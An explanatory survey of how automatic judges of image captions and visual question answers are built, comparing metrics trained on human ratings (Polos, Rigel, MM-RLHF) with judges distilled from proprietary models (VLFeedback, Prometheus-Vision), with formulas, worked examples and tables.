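# Training automatic judges of image captions and visual question answers: human preferences or distillation from proprietary models

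## What a judge model does and what it has to be taught

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in words, and visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about one. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, now do both. A team that compares many model versions on thousands of images cannot have people evaluate every output, so it uses a judge model instead. The judge is a VLM, or a smaller learned metric, that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use the scores to rank models, to pick the best of several outputs (Best-of-N), or to train another model, with the judge serving as a reward model.

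*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* by Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) includes the captions "two brown horses beside a red fence" and "two brown horses beside a blue fence". If the photograph shows a red fence, a good judge ranks the first caption higher. If a user asks what colour the fence is, a good judge also ranks the one-word answer "Red" above the fluent but wrong "The fence is a deep blue that sets off the horses' coats". Both decisions depend on the colour of the fence, which the judge can only learn from the picture.

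A third caption, "two horses outdoors", is also true. Whether it is worse than the longer true caption depends on what readers want. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) note in *CLIPScore* that people often prefer correctness to specificity, though opinions vary among blind and low-vision users. So a judge has to learn to check text against an image, and also how people weigh detail, relevance and fluency once the facts are right, which it can't learn from the image.

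### Measuring agreement with people

Judges are usually tested by their agreement with human verdicts. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same image and prompt, with a label for the better one. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it favours the output labelled better, and guessing gives 50%. PASCAL-50S, a widely used test set, contains 4,000 pairs of captions with 48 human votes on each pair, and the majority vote counts as correct. Papers differ in how they treat tied scores. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) counted them as correct in *SPICE*, while Hessel and colleagues broke ties at random.

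When people have graded captions one at a time, researchers use a rank correlation, generally Kendall's τ. It measures how often the judge orders two captions with different human grades the same way as people did (concordant) or the opposite way (discordant). Without ties, τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people grade four captions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge swaps the middle two. Five of the six pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so τ is 4/6, or about 0.67. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order.

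Human grades on a four- or five-step scale produce many ties, so most captioning papers report a variant:

τ_c = 2(C − D) / (n²(m − 1)/m)

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, n is the number of graded samples, and m is the number of distinct grades. Papers often report the result multiplied by 100.

### Why word overlap and image-text similarity fall short

The oldest caption metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr, do not use the image. They compare a caption with human-written reference captions of the same image and count shared words and phrases. Against the reference "two brown horses beside a red fence", the blue-fence caption matches in six of seven words. "A pair of chestnut ponies near a crimson railing" describes the same scene as the reference but matches only in the word "a". Anderson and colleagues found the same problem in real captions, where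 descriptions of a girl on a tennis court and a giraffe in a field were scored as similar because both contained "standing on top of a". Their metric, SPICE, breaks captions down into objects, attributes and relations and compares those. On Flickr8K, a photo collection with expert grades from 1 to 4 for 5,822 captions, SPICE reached a τ of only 0.45, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr.

CLIPScore drops the references and uses the image. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into vectors, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web so that matching pairs get similar vectors. With v for the image vector and c for the caption vector, the score is

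CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 because the cosine ranges from about 0 to 0.4 in practice. Hessel and colleagues measured a τ_c of 0.51 for CLIPScore on the expert grades of Flickr8K, compared with 0.45 for SPICE and 0.31 for BLEU-4, the version of BLEU that counts phrases of up to four words.

However, one vector is a coarse summary of a whole caption. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) report in *BEiTScore* that CLIP-based metrics often treat a caption as a "bag of words", so "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" can get similar scores. Standard CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), too few for a detailed description. The FOIL test pairs a true caption with a copy in which one noun phrase is replaced by a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore favoured the true caption in 87.2% of pairs,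 while CIDEr, which had four reference captions to compare against, did so in 90.6%. CLIPScore does worse when the choice is a matter of taste. On PASCAL-50S, it chose the preferred caption in 99.3% of cases when one of two human captions was wrong, but in only 56.5% when both were correct.

*Polos* (Wada, Kaneda and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Flickr8K, the best metric before its own learned one had a correlation of about 0.56 with human judgments, while the correlation among people was about 0.73. If there were no ties, the metric would agree with people on the order of about 78% of pairs, and people would agree with each other on about 86%. In one of the paper's examples, a caption named the wrong animal. People gave it an average score of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, but RefPAC-S, a CLIP-based metric that also uses references, gave it 0.903.

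The 0.73 comes from Anderson and colleagues and is less reliable than its frequent use suggests. Feinglass and Yang (2021), in *SMURF*, reported that the comparison is flawed because the expert grades and crowd votes on Flickr8K overlap on few captions, and many of those are ties. On a subset without ties, they found 0.655 for agreement among people and 0.716 for their own rule-based metric. The gap between 0.56 and 0.73 therefore probably overstates how far the metrics lagged behind human agreement.

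A metric can agree with one person's grade better than a second person does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* that each person's grade is a noisy estimate of the average opinion, which a metric can track more closely. *VELA* (2025), a metric for long captions, correlated better with the reference ratings than individual human evaluators did on descriptiveness and fluency, but worse on relevance. The best recent metrics score about 0.60 on Flickr8K's expert grades. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.599 for *Rigel* (2026), a large model refined on human judgments, and Gomes and colleagues report 0.602 for their own metric.

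### One output or two, with or without references

A pointwise judge scores one output at a time, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. Judging 16 candidate captions takes one pointwise score each, or 120 pairwise verdicts if each caption is compared with every other. Wada and colleagues prefer scores for captions for a different reason. They argue that ranking two captions means little if one describes the foreground and the other the background. A pairwise judge has the advantage that it can compare the two texts directly and look for where they differ. But VLMs tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so careful users run each comparison in both orders.

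Either kind of judge can work with or without references. Wada and colleagues used them because metrics without references had previously done worse. Gomes and colleagues left them out, arguing that human-written captions are rarely available in real use. How much references help depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues prompted the open model InternVL3.5-8B to grade captions both ways. Adding references raised its correlation with the ratings in Polaris, the collection published with Polos, from 58.6 to 60.5, but its correlation with Flickr8K's expert grades fell from 55.9 to 55.4.

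In VQA, a known correct answer serves as the reference. Multiple-choice and numerical questions have one, so a simple comparison is often enough. A judge is hard to avoid for long answers and explanations, which usually have no known correct answer.

### Three forms of judge

A regression on ratings is the smallest of the three. A network turns the image, the caption and any references into numerical features, and a few further layers turn the features into a score. Training reduces the difference between that score and the human rating. If people gave a caption 0.75 on average and the network returns 0.60, the squared error, which Polos uses, is 0.0225, and the absolute difference, which Gomes and colleagues use, is 0.15. The output is on the raters' scale, so a single score can be interpreted without comparing it with others.

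A scalar reward model starts from a full VLM. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes the standard design, in which a small added layer, the value head, converts the model's final internal state into one number, r(x, y), for the input x and the response y. Each response needs its own pass through the model. Training usually relies on preference pairs, which don't require numerical grades.

The remaining form is a VLM that writes its judgment as text. In the basic version, described in *MSRL* (2026), the model receives a prompt with the task and two responses, and generates the token A or B. The model in *Omni-Reward* (2025) writes an explanation, or rationale, before stating its preference. Some papers call the rationale a critique or a reasoning trace.

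According to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), VLM-based judges that output a scalar score are simple and need little compute to run but are hard to interpret, whereas those that write out their judgments depend heavily on the understanding and reasoning already present in the underlying VLM. Regression metrics need even less compute, and Gomes and colleagues report that theirs is 30 to 100 times faster than judges built on large language models.

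Mixed designs exist too. *BaseReward* (2025) lists one in which the model writes a critique and a value head scores it. Zhang and colleagues prompt a VLM for a grade from 0 to 9 and average the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of taking the printed digit. With 70% on 7 and 30% on 8, the grade is 7.3, or 0.81 after division by 9. This avoids the many ties that whole digits would produce.

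### The Bradley–Terry loss

A preference pair contains no grade, only the information that one output is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links this information to scores. It sets the probability that the better output wins at σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

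loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Suppose the judge gives the red-fence caption 2 and the blue-fence caption 1. The gap is +1, σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the gap is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27 and the loss is about 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. Training changes the weights to widen the gap in favour of the better caption, and each pair's effect is scaled by 1 − σ(gap), which is about 0.27 for the correct order above and 0.73 for the reversed one. Pairs that the judge already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect.

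The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the loss unchanged, and the amount added can vary from one prompt to the next. Li and colleagues stress that a score of 0.8 from such a model therefore has no stable meaning across prompts. The model can rank captions of the same photograph, but its training provides no basis for a rule such as "accept everything above 0.8".

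### Outputs, verdict and rationale

A training example for a judge contains an image, a prompt and up to three other parts: the outputs to be judged, the verdict on them and a rationale. An example from *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has all three. The image shows a city skyline, and a VLM describes modern skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys with glass facades. The same VLM is then told to insert errors, and its altered version describes brick colonial buildings of 10 to 15 storeys. The verdict is that the original is better, because the altered version was written to contain errors. For the rationale, the judge in training writes several explanations, and the researchers keep those that reach the right verdict.

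Other data sets divide the work between people and machines differently. For Flickr8K, people wrote the captions, a retrieval system matched them to images, and experts graded the resulting pairs. The data set has no rationales. For Polaris, captioning models wrote the captions and people graded them. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Silkie, a project in which twelve models wrote responses and GPT-4V, a proprietary OpenAI model, evaluated them.

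A phrase like "trained on human data" is therefore ambiguous. People may have chosen between answers that a proprietary model wrote, or a proprietary model may have written the rationales for verdicts that people gave. Regressions and scalar reward models need no rationales. Even a judge that writes rationales can be trained without example rationales. *Omni-Reward* trains a judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its stated preference matches the label without prescribing the wording of its explanation.

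The verdicts a judge is trained on determine what it treats as better. Lin and colleagues observe that these verdicts have come mainly from people who rate or compare outputs and from large proprietary models such as GPT and Claude. In distillation, a smaller model, the student, becomes a judge by learning to reproduce the verdicts of a proprietary model, the teacher. Distilled verdicts also depend indirectly on people, because the teacher's makers relied on a great deal of human annotation.

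## Learning from human ratings and comparisons

An automatic judge can learn from people's grades of individual outputs or from their rankings of several outputs for the same image. Polos, a caption metric from 2024, was trained on grades. MM-RLHF, a 2025 project on answers to questions about images and videos, collected rankings and the annotators' written reasons for them. Newer metrics outperform Polos, but it is simple enough to trace from the raters' grades to the final score, and later collections include its data.

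### The Polaris ratings

Wada and colleagues needed human ratings to train Polos, their automatic judge of captions. Composite, the largest earlier collection they considered, had about 12,000 ratings, with only one annotator per caption. Most captions in Flickr8K had low ratings, and none came from a captioning model.

Wada and colleagues built their own collection, Polaris, by having ten captioning models describe 13,691 images from two standard photo sets. The models date from 2015 to 2023, and the researchers included old ones to get captions of varying quality. On a crowdsourcing service, 550 people graded the captions on a five-point scale, considering fluency, relevance and descriptiveness. The researchers removed raters who answered implausibly fast or always gave the same grade, which left 131,020 judgments, and rescaled the remaining grades to between 0 and 1.

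Wada and colleagues report about eight raters per caption in Polaris, but this is true of only part of the collection. Zhang and colleagues audited Polaris and two later collections in 2026 and found that 63% of the image-caption pairs in Polaris's training and test sets have a single rating, which is the lowest possible grade in 99.7% of cases. The other pairs have about six ratings each, and the average over all pairs is three ratings.

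*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) uses Polaris as an example of clean labels because it averages several raters' scores. That is fair for the captions with several ratings, but most have only one. Relying on a single rating probably does little harm, since most captions with the lowest grade plainly don't belong to the image.

### How Polos turns ratings into a score

Polos represents each caption with two vectors, one from CLIP and one from RoBERTa, a text-only language model. CLIP also supplies a vector for the image. Wada and colleagues added RoBERTa because CLIP was trained mostly on short web captions and may represent full sentences poorly.

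The metric then makes three comparisons: the caption with a reference in CLIP's vectors, the caption with the image in CLIP's vectors, and the caption with the reference in RoBERTa's vectors. For each pair of vectors c and r, it builds a longer one:

F(c, r) = [c; r; |c − r|; c ⊙ r]

The semicolons join the parts end to end. |c − r| is the absolute difference at each position, and c ⊙ r is the product at each position. For example, if c = (0.8, 0.6) and r = (1, 0), the differences are 0.2 and 0.6, and the products are 0.8 and 0. Both vectors have length 1, so the sum of the products, 0.8, is their cosine. CLIPScore uses only that sum, while Polos keeps the positions separate so that training can give more weight to the ones that predict raters' judgments.

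A small neural network turns the joined vectors into a score between 0 and 1. Polos trains with squared error, which suits raters who disagree because nobody has to decide who is right. If three people give a caption 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the prediction with the smallest total squared error is their mean, 0.75.

Polos repeats the calculation for every reference and keeps the highest score. People describe different things in the same photograph, and a caption that agrees well with one of them shouldn't lose points because the others wrote about something else. When Wada and colleagues averaged over the references instead, the correlation with human grades on Polaris fell from 57.8 to 52.1. (Correlations in this section are values of Kendall's τ multiplied by 100.)

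They also removed other parts one at a time. Without the differences and products, the correlation on Composite dropped from 57.6 to 39.3. Removing the image lowered the correlation by less than one point on each of the three datasets they tried. So when good references are available, Polos judges a caption mainly by comparing its text with theirs.

Training took 4.6 hours on one graphics processor, and scoring a caption takes about 7 milliseconds.

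### Small gains from more ratings

On Polaris, Polos beat RefPAC-S, the strongest earlier metric in the comparison, by 1.8 points. On three collections it had not trained on, its lead was only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Its lead was larger on the PASCAL-50S pairs in which both captions were correct, where it agreed with the majority in 70.0% of cases, compared with 67.7% for RefPAC-S.

Wada and colleagues examined 100 captions for which Polos's score differed from the human grade by at least 0.25, one step on the raters' scale. In 29 cases, Polos overrated a caption that lacked detail. For example, it gave 0.79 to a caption that mentioned a teddy bear in a cardboard box but left out the other things in the box, while people gave it 0.50. In another 22 cases, Polos overrated a caption with wrong details. In 15, it scored a correct caption too low because the caption described a different part of the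 scene from the references, and in nine, the human grade was wrong.

In *DENEB*, Matsuda, Wada and Sugiura (2024) extended Polaris into Nebula, a collection with 32,978 images and 805 raters, because they thought Polaris had too few images for its number of ratings. Their metric, also called DENEB, processes all references for an image together. In their example, one reference for a photograph mentions only a person and another only a dog. A metric that compares the caption "A person walking a dog" with one reference at a time can undervalue it, because neither reference mentions both. With an encoder of comparable size, DENEB gained only 0.1 to 0.3 points over Polos on the rated collections. It improved more on FOIL, the test in which each false caption has one wrong noun phrase. With one reference, DENEB picked the true caption in 95.1% of pairs, compared with 93.2% for Polos.

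Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*, continued this approach with a larger collection, Spica, which has 333,397 judgments from 2,360 people. Their metric, Pearl, works with or without references. They also trained the same metrics on both Nebula and Spica. Spica's training set has about four times as many image-caption pairs as Nebula's, by Zhang and colleagues' count, but training on it instead of Nebula raised correlations only slightly, by 0.2 to 0.7 points for DENEB and 0.7 to 1.2 for Pearl.

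A larger underlying model can improve a metric further. *Rigel* starts from a VLM with about two billion parameters and uses two training phases. In the first phase, a small scoring layer learns to reproduce the probabilities that the VLM gives to the grades 1 to 5. In the second, human grades adjust the VLM while the scoring layer stays fixed. The table compares these metrics with RefPAC-S, which does not learn from human grades. All the metrics in the table use references.

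| Metric | Composite | Flickr8K, expert grades | Flickr8K, crowd votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefPAC-S | 57.3 | 55.9 | 37.6 |
| Polos | 57.6 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| DENEB | 57.9 | 56.5 | 38.0 |
| Pearl | 60.4 | 58.6 | 38.6 |
| Rigel | 66.1 | 59.0 | 40.4 |

The columns are not comparable. For the crowd votes, three people answered yes or no for each caption, and the share of yes answers became the score (*EXPERT*, 2025). Papers report a different version of Kendall's τ for these votes.

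It is harder to say how much of Rigel's result comes from human grades. Without references, its correlation with Flickr8K's expert grades was 22.6 after the first phase alone and 59.9 after both phases. The 22.6 probably reflects a badly calibrated scoring layer more than a lack of human guidance, because Zhang and colleagues got 53 to 56 on the same grades by prompting open VLMs for a rating. On one collection of video captions, Rigel did slightly better before training on the human grades (43.2) than after (42.1).

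Zhang and colleagues tested Polos more directly. Using the same CLIP-based features as Polos, they fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, to the same Polaris ratings. They found no reliable difference between the formula and Polos on the three recent test sets, from Polaris, Nebula and Spica. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a newer encoder, raised the formula's results by 1.2 to 1.9 points. The open VLMs, which had no training on caption ratings, ranked first on these test sets when given references. Rigel ranked first on the three older collections in the table.

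Human ratings are therefore useful for adjusting a judge, but much of the judge's accuracy comes from the encoder or VLM it is built on. A team with a fixed budget may gain more from switching to a newer base model than from collecting another hundred thousand ratings of the same kind.

### How much raters disagree

Disagreement among raters may be one reason why extra grades add so little. A common measure is Krippendorff's α:

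α = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the disagreement in the actual ratings, and D_chance is the disagreement expected if the ratings were unrelated to the captions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. *Rigel* lists values of 0.44 for Spica, 0.37 for an older caption collection called CapEval1K, and 0.45 for its own video captions. At 0.44, raters disagree 56% as much as they would by chance.

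People mostly agree on which captions are very bad. To measure agreement on the rest, Zhang and colleagues excluded all ratings with the lowest grade and compared each remaining rating with the average that other people had given the same caption. The correlation was 31 on Polaris and 30 on Spica, but 52.5 on Flickr8K, where three experts had graded each caption. Expertise may explain part of the gap, but the captions and grading scales also differ.

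Averaging ratings from more people reduces noise. If raters err independently, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so an average over eight people has about a third of one person's error. But eight ratings of one caption take as much work as one rating each of eight captions, and training a metric also requires a variety of captions. As a compromise, *Rigel* had an expert review any video caption whose grades differed by three or more steps on the five-point scale.

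Some of the disagreement comes from raters valuing different qualities rather than from error. Raters for Polaris and Nebula had to consider fluency, relevance and descriptiveness but gave each caption only one score. A rater who cares about detail and one who cares about readable sentences can therefore score the same caption differently, and the metric receives only the conflicting scores. *VELA* criticises these collections for offering a single perspective and points to two others that separate the criteria, though both are far smaller than Polaris. One has 4,500 judgments on five criteria, including correctness, completeness and fluency. The other has 2,500 judgments on precision (whether what the caption mentions is right) and recall (whether it covers what matters).

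### MM-RLHF: rankings with reasons

Answers to questions about images need more detailed feedback than one-line captions because they can be wrong in more ways. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for scores, a ranking and written reasons. The name refers to multimodal reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training a model on what people prefer.

The team started with more than 10 million samples from existing data sets, covering conversation, captions, multiple-choice questions and other tasks. Nearly 84% of the image questions called for short answers, so the researchers set a ratio of four long-answer to five short-answer to one multiple-choice question. They then sorted the images into 100 groups by similarity and drew samples from every group. After they added videos and safety-related questions, the set had 29,997 queries, including 9,575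 image questions with long answers.

For the image and safety queries, the answers came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with 72 billion parameters each. Video queries went to GPT-4o and two open models. More than 50 annotators worked on the answers for two months, while eight experts checked samples and sent poor work back. The annotators scored each answer on three dimensions:

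- faithfulness: whether it describes the objects in the image, their attributes and their relations correctly;
- helpfulness: whether it addresses what the user asked;
- ethical considerations: whether it respects safety, privacy and fairness.

The annotators gave a reason for each score, then ranked all answers to the query and explained the ranking. Four ranked answers yield up to six preference pairs, and the 30,000 queries produced more than 120,000 pairs in total.

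A preference pair needs a winner, so ties would normally be discarded. The annotators instead turned them into usable pairs by hand. If all answers were equally bad, they wrote a correct one. If several were equally good, they made a worse version by inserting an error, such as a false detail in a long description or a wrong option in a multiple-choice answer. These errors are perturbations, like the false details in Lin and colleagues' skyline description, but people wrote them, and only when the ranking produced no winner.

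### What the annotation cost

Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that a long-answer image question took more than eight minutes on average. At that rate, 9,575 questions would take at least about 1,280 hours, or 32 40-hour weeks. Elsewhere they give an average of six minutes for long responses, which would reduce the total to about 960 hours. Each total covers less than a third of the queries and excludes the experts' checks and any work annotators had to redo.

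Ranking uses annotators' time efficiently because one close reading of four long answers yields six pairwise comparisons. At eight minutes per question, each comparison takes less than a minute and a half. Collecting the six pairs separately would require reading each answer three times.

Still, the cost limits who can build such a collection and how often. According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues, most earlier hand-annotated collections for aligning VLMs had fewer than 10,000 samples. They propose using their reward model alongside human annotators in future, which would lower the cost but also mix the model's judgments into the next round of labels.

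### A reward model that explains before it scores

The standard scalar reward model learns only from which answer was preferred. Zhang, Yu and colleagues wanted theirs to learn from the reasons for the preference too. They built it from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open VLM, with one part that writes a critique of an answer and another that reads the question, answer and critique and returns a score.

Each part has its own loss. For the critique, it is the usual loss for text generation:

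L_critique = −Σ log p(c_t | c_1 … c_(t−1), x, y)

Here x is the query with its image, y is the answer, and c_t is the critique's token at position t. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each next token in the training critique. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.30.

The scoring part uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with the critiques as extra input:

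L_score = −log σ(r(x, y_better, c_better) − r(x, y_worse, c_worse))

Training minimises the sum of the two. During training, the scoring part receives critiques from the training data rather than the model's own, because the model's early attempts would be full of mistakes. In use, the model writes its own critique first and then scores the answer based on it, so a wrong critique can lead to a wrong score.

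The annotators' notes were accurate but too brief to make good training texts, so the team had GPT-4o expand them. The team instructed it to keep the strengths and weaknesses that the annotator had named and to add nothing speculative.

To measure what the reasons contributed, the researchers used a small test set of 170 pairs from the same collection. They report the share of pairs the model ranks correctly and a stricter measure called ACC+, which is the share of samples for which it ranks all pairs correctly.

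| Version of the reward model | Pairs correct | ACC+ |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only, no reasons | 75% | 50% |
| Trained with the annotators' short reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Trained with expanded reasons | 85% | 67% |
| Expanded reasons in training, human reasons at test time | 93% | 87% |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that the short reasons raised ACC+ by 5 points, although the scores they give differ by 7. With the expanded reasons, the model scored 17 points higher than the version without reasons. When the model was given the annotators' reasons at test time, it scored around 90% on both measures.

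However, the test is very small. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 46 samples, so the gain of 17 points amounts to eight samples. The baseline is also uncertain, because its category results add up to 26 correct samples, or 57%, but the team reports 50% overall. If the category results are right, the short reasons added no correct samples and the expanded ones added five.

The improvement also depended on the type of question. For long answers, ACC+ rose from 40% without reasons to 100% with expanded ones, and for videos it rose from 60% to 80%. For multiple-choice and short-answer questions, it fell by 10 points each, a difference of one sample per category. Reasons seem to help when there is a lot of text to check, but there is no sign in these results that they help a judge decide whether a one-word answer is right.

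The figure of about 90% also needs careful interpretation, because the people who wrote the reasons had also decided the ranking, and a note that an answer is incorrect reveals much of the verdict. The result shows that the model can turn a good critique into a good score, and that its own critiques are the weak point. It doesn't show that better training would close the gap. Even with human reasons, the model got the full ranking right for only one of the six safety samples.

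On VL-RewardBench, a public test with preference pairs from other sources, the reward model averaged 50.2%. The best open model in the comparison, with 26 billion parameters, reached 45.7%, and GPT-4o reached 62.4%. On the team's own test, the reward model scored higher than GPT-4o, with an ACC+ of 67% compared with 50%. The same annotators labelled both that test and the reward model's training data, so the model may have learned their standards.

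### Proprietary models in a human-labelled collection

MM-RLHF used human judgments, but it also used proprietary models at several stages. It classified questions as long or short by the length of GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o and Claude wrote many of the answers that people ranked, and GPT-4o wrote the longer critiques used to train the reward model to explain its judgments.

The last of these matters most for the comparison with distillation. Expanding the short reasons raised ACC+ by 10 points, at least as much as adding short reasons had. The annotator made the judgment, but GPT-4o supplied wording and detail, so the 67% is not the result of human feedback alone. An open model might be able to do the same rewriting, in which case the proprietary model may be convenient rather than necessary.

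Polaris differs in this respect because its captions came from published research models. Such a collection is easier to build for short captions, which need only a grade, not a written explanation.

### The case for paying people

Zhang, Yu and colleagues defend the expense with examples in which GPT-4o, given the same ranking criteria, made mistakes as an annotator. One question asked for the length of a side in a geometric figure but did not give enough information to calculate it. Two models gave an answer anyway, and GPT-4o ranked one of these wrong answers first. The human annotator noticed that the problem had no solution. In another case, the answer options contradicted the question, and the annotator rejected every response and supplied a better one. In a third, the question asked about a detail that wasn't in the image.

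In all these cases, the right response is to reject the question, but a model that has to rank answers tends to rank them anyway. Long answers are hard to judge for a different reason: two good descriptions may differ in a single wrong detail. The examples make a plausible case for human annotators, but the team selected them to illustrate its point, and they don't show how often such cases occur. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer ones may notice more of these flaws.

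The team's second argument comes from using its data for direct preference optimisation, which trains a VLM on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training on the human-ranked answers improved LLaVA-OneVision-7B far more than training on the model's own answers, ranked by a reward model. But the human-ranked answers came from larger and stronger models, so better answers, rather than human ranking, could explain much of the difference.

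### Corrections and votes

For LLaVA-RLHF (2023), people compared two answers and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, meaning statements that the image does not support. This is quicker than scoring three dimensions and writing reasons, but a judge trained on such labels mainly learns about one kind of fault. Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that the collection is mostly natural photographs and conversation, and that reward models trained on such data give poor guidance on charts or mathematics.

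In RLHF-V (2024), annotators corrected the hallucinated parts of a model's answer, and the original and corrected versions formed a preference pair. If a model wrote that a fence is blue and the annotator changed this to red, the two versions differ only in the word that was wrong. When annotators instead rank two independent answers, the judge has to infer which of many differences mattered. The disadvantage of corrections is that annotators have to find and fix every error.

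Arena votes need no paid annotators. On WildVision's arena, users upload an image, ask a question and vote on the answers of two models whose names they can't see. The votes concern questions that people really have, and new votes keep arriving as new models come out. However, users follow no common guidelines, and nobody checks whether they looked closely at the picture. Because a vote can reflect a pleasant style as easily as a correct answer, arena votes are better evidence of what users like than of which answer is faithful to the image.

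### Who the raters are

A larger group of raters is not necessarily more varied. MM-RLHF used a few annotators who all followed one detailed set of guidelines. This helps consistency, but a judge trained on their rankings learns the priorities of the team that wrote the guidelines. Polaris and Spica used far more raters, but anyone who grades a caption against a photograph has to be able to see it. Blind people are among the readers who depend on captions most, and they can't take part in this kind of rating in the same way, so even a million grades could reveal little about how much detail they want.

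Averaging ratings reduces the errors that individual raters make independently, but a preference that most raters share stays in the average, and the judge learns it.

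## Distilling a judge from a proprietary model

The annotators of MM-RLHF took two months to grade answers to about 30,000 queries. A proprietary VLM can grade the same kinds of answers for a fraction of a cent each. To distil a judge, researchers collect many such grades and train an open model on them. They pay the proprietary model's owner once, for the training data, and can then run the judge on their own hardware.

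### From the teacher's output to the student's weights

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect images, questions and the outputs to judge, preferably from models of very different quality, so that the grades vary.
2. Insert each output into an evaluation prompt, which states the criteria, the scale and the form of the verdict, and sometimes includes a reference answer.
3. Send the prompt and the image to the teacher, and record its score and rationale.
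4. Train the student to produce the recorded text when it receives the same image and prompt.

One training example in *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a photograph of a miniature train in a park. A model describes a small train with four red cars on a track, with potted plants nearby. The recorded rationale for its score of 85 is that these details are correct but the description leaves out a building and a wooden fence. A second training example pairs this description with one that gives the train six cars. The recorded verdict favours the four-car description on the grounds that the other gets the count wrong.

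The student is trained with the text-generation loss that MM-RLHF used for critiques, which LLaVA-Critic applies to both the verdict and the rationale. This loss treats a score as text. If the target is 85, the loss on the score depends only on the probability that the student gives to "85", so it is no lower for a student that otherwise favours 84 than for one that favours 20. The squared error in Polos would penalise 84 far less than 20. A rationale also has many more tokens than a score, so most of the loss comes from the wording of the explanation.

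For a scalar reward model, developers turn the teacher's scores into preference pairs, discard the rationales and train with the Bradley–Terry loss. Neither version of the basic procedure includes a check on whether the teacher's judgments are correct.

### VLFeedback

*Silkie* (2023) introduced VLFeedback, an early large collection of teacher verdicts on VLM answers. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the full version, which has 82,400 instructions. At least four models from a pool of twelve answered each instruction. GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, and explained its ratings. The answers form 399,400 preference pairs.

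To save money, the team had GPT-4V rate four answers on all three criteria in one request. This cost about $0.004 per instruction, or roughly $330 for the whole collection. The human labels in LLaVA-RLHF cost $0.50 per sample, about 125 times as much. (Li, Xie and colleagues put the ratio at about 45, which doesn't follow from their own figures.)

Volunteers compared 200 pairs under the same guidelines as GPT-4V. They agreed with GPT-4V on 76% of the pairs and with each other on 76%. On another 200 pairs, from prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, they agreed with GPT-4V on 71% and with each other on 69%. With samples this small, each percentage has a margin of about six points either way, so GPT-4V was about as good a substitute for one volunteer as another volunteer. A majority vote among several people should be more reliable than GPT-4V or a single volunteer. In some of the disagreements,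 GPT-4V had misread the image.

The team used the pairs to train an answering model, Silkie, and did not build a separate judge. GPT-4V was both the rater and one of the twelve answering models, and it gave its own answers an average of 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the next best model. Its ratings might therefore have reflected little more than which model wrote each answer. To test this, Li, Xie and colleagues trained a second model on pairs in which GPT-4V's answer always won. This training lowered the score on a perception test from 1,439 to 1,210, while training on the actual ratings raised it to 1,540, so the ratings did contain more than a preference for GPT-4V's own answers. The team attributes much of the fall to detailed answers that ignored the required format.

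### Prometheus-Vision

In *Prometheus-Vision*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) wanted a judge that could apply any criterion a user might name. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, each with one criterion and a description of each score from 1 to 5. One criterion in the paper is whether an answer recognises a picture of a dachshund as a parody of the Mona Lisa. GPT-4V expanded the 50 rubrics to 15,000 and wrote two instructions for each, with reference answers.

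GPT-4V also wrote the answers to be judged. For every instruction, the team asked it for five answers, one deserving each score from 1 to 5, with matching feedback. This produced 150,000 examples, 30,000 for each score. The even spread is useful because a student can't do well by giving everything a 4. But GPT-4V wrote each answer to fit a given score instead of scoring an existing answer, so the label is right only if the answer has the intended quality. A deliberately mediocre answer may also contain different faults from those that weak models produce.

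The students were two versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They learned to write the feedback before the score. Lee and colleagues compared the students' scores with new scores from GPT-4V. They also ran GPT-4V repeatedly on the same material to see how consistent its scores were. The table gives the larger student's Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

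| Test material | Student and GPT-4V | GPT-4V and itself |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench, long answers | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| VisIT-Bench, long answers | 0.574 | 0.824 |
| VQAv2, short answers | 0.393 | 0.681 |
| TextVQA, short answers about text in images | 0.512 | 0.791 |
| COCO captions | 0.508 | 0.579 |
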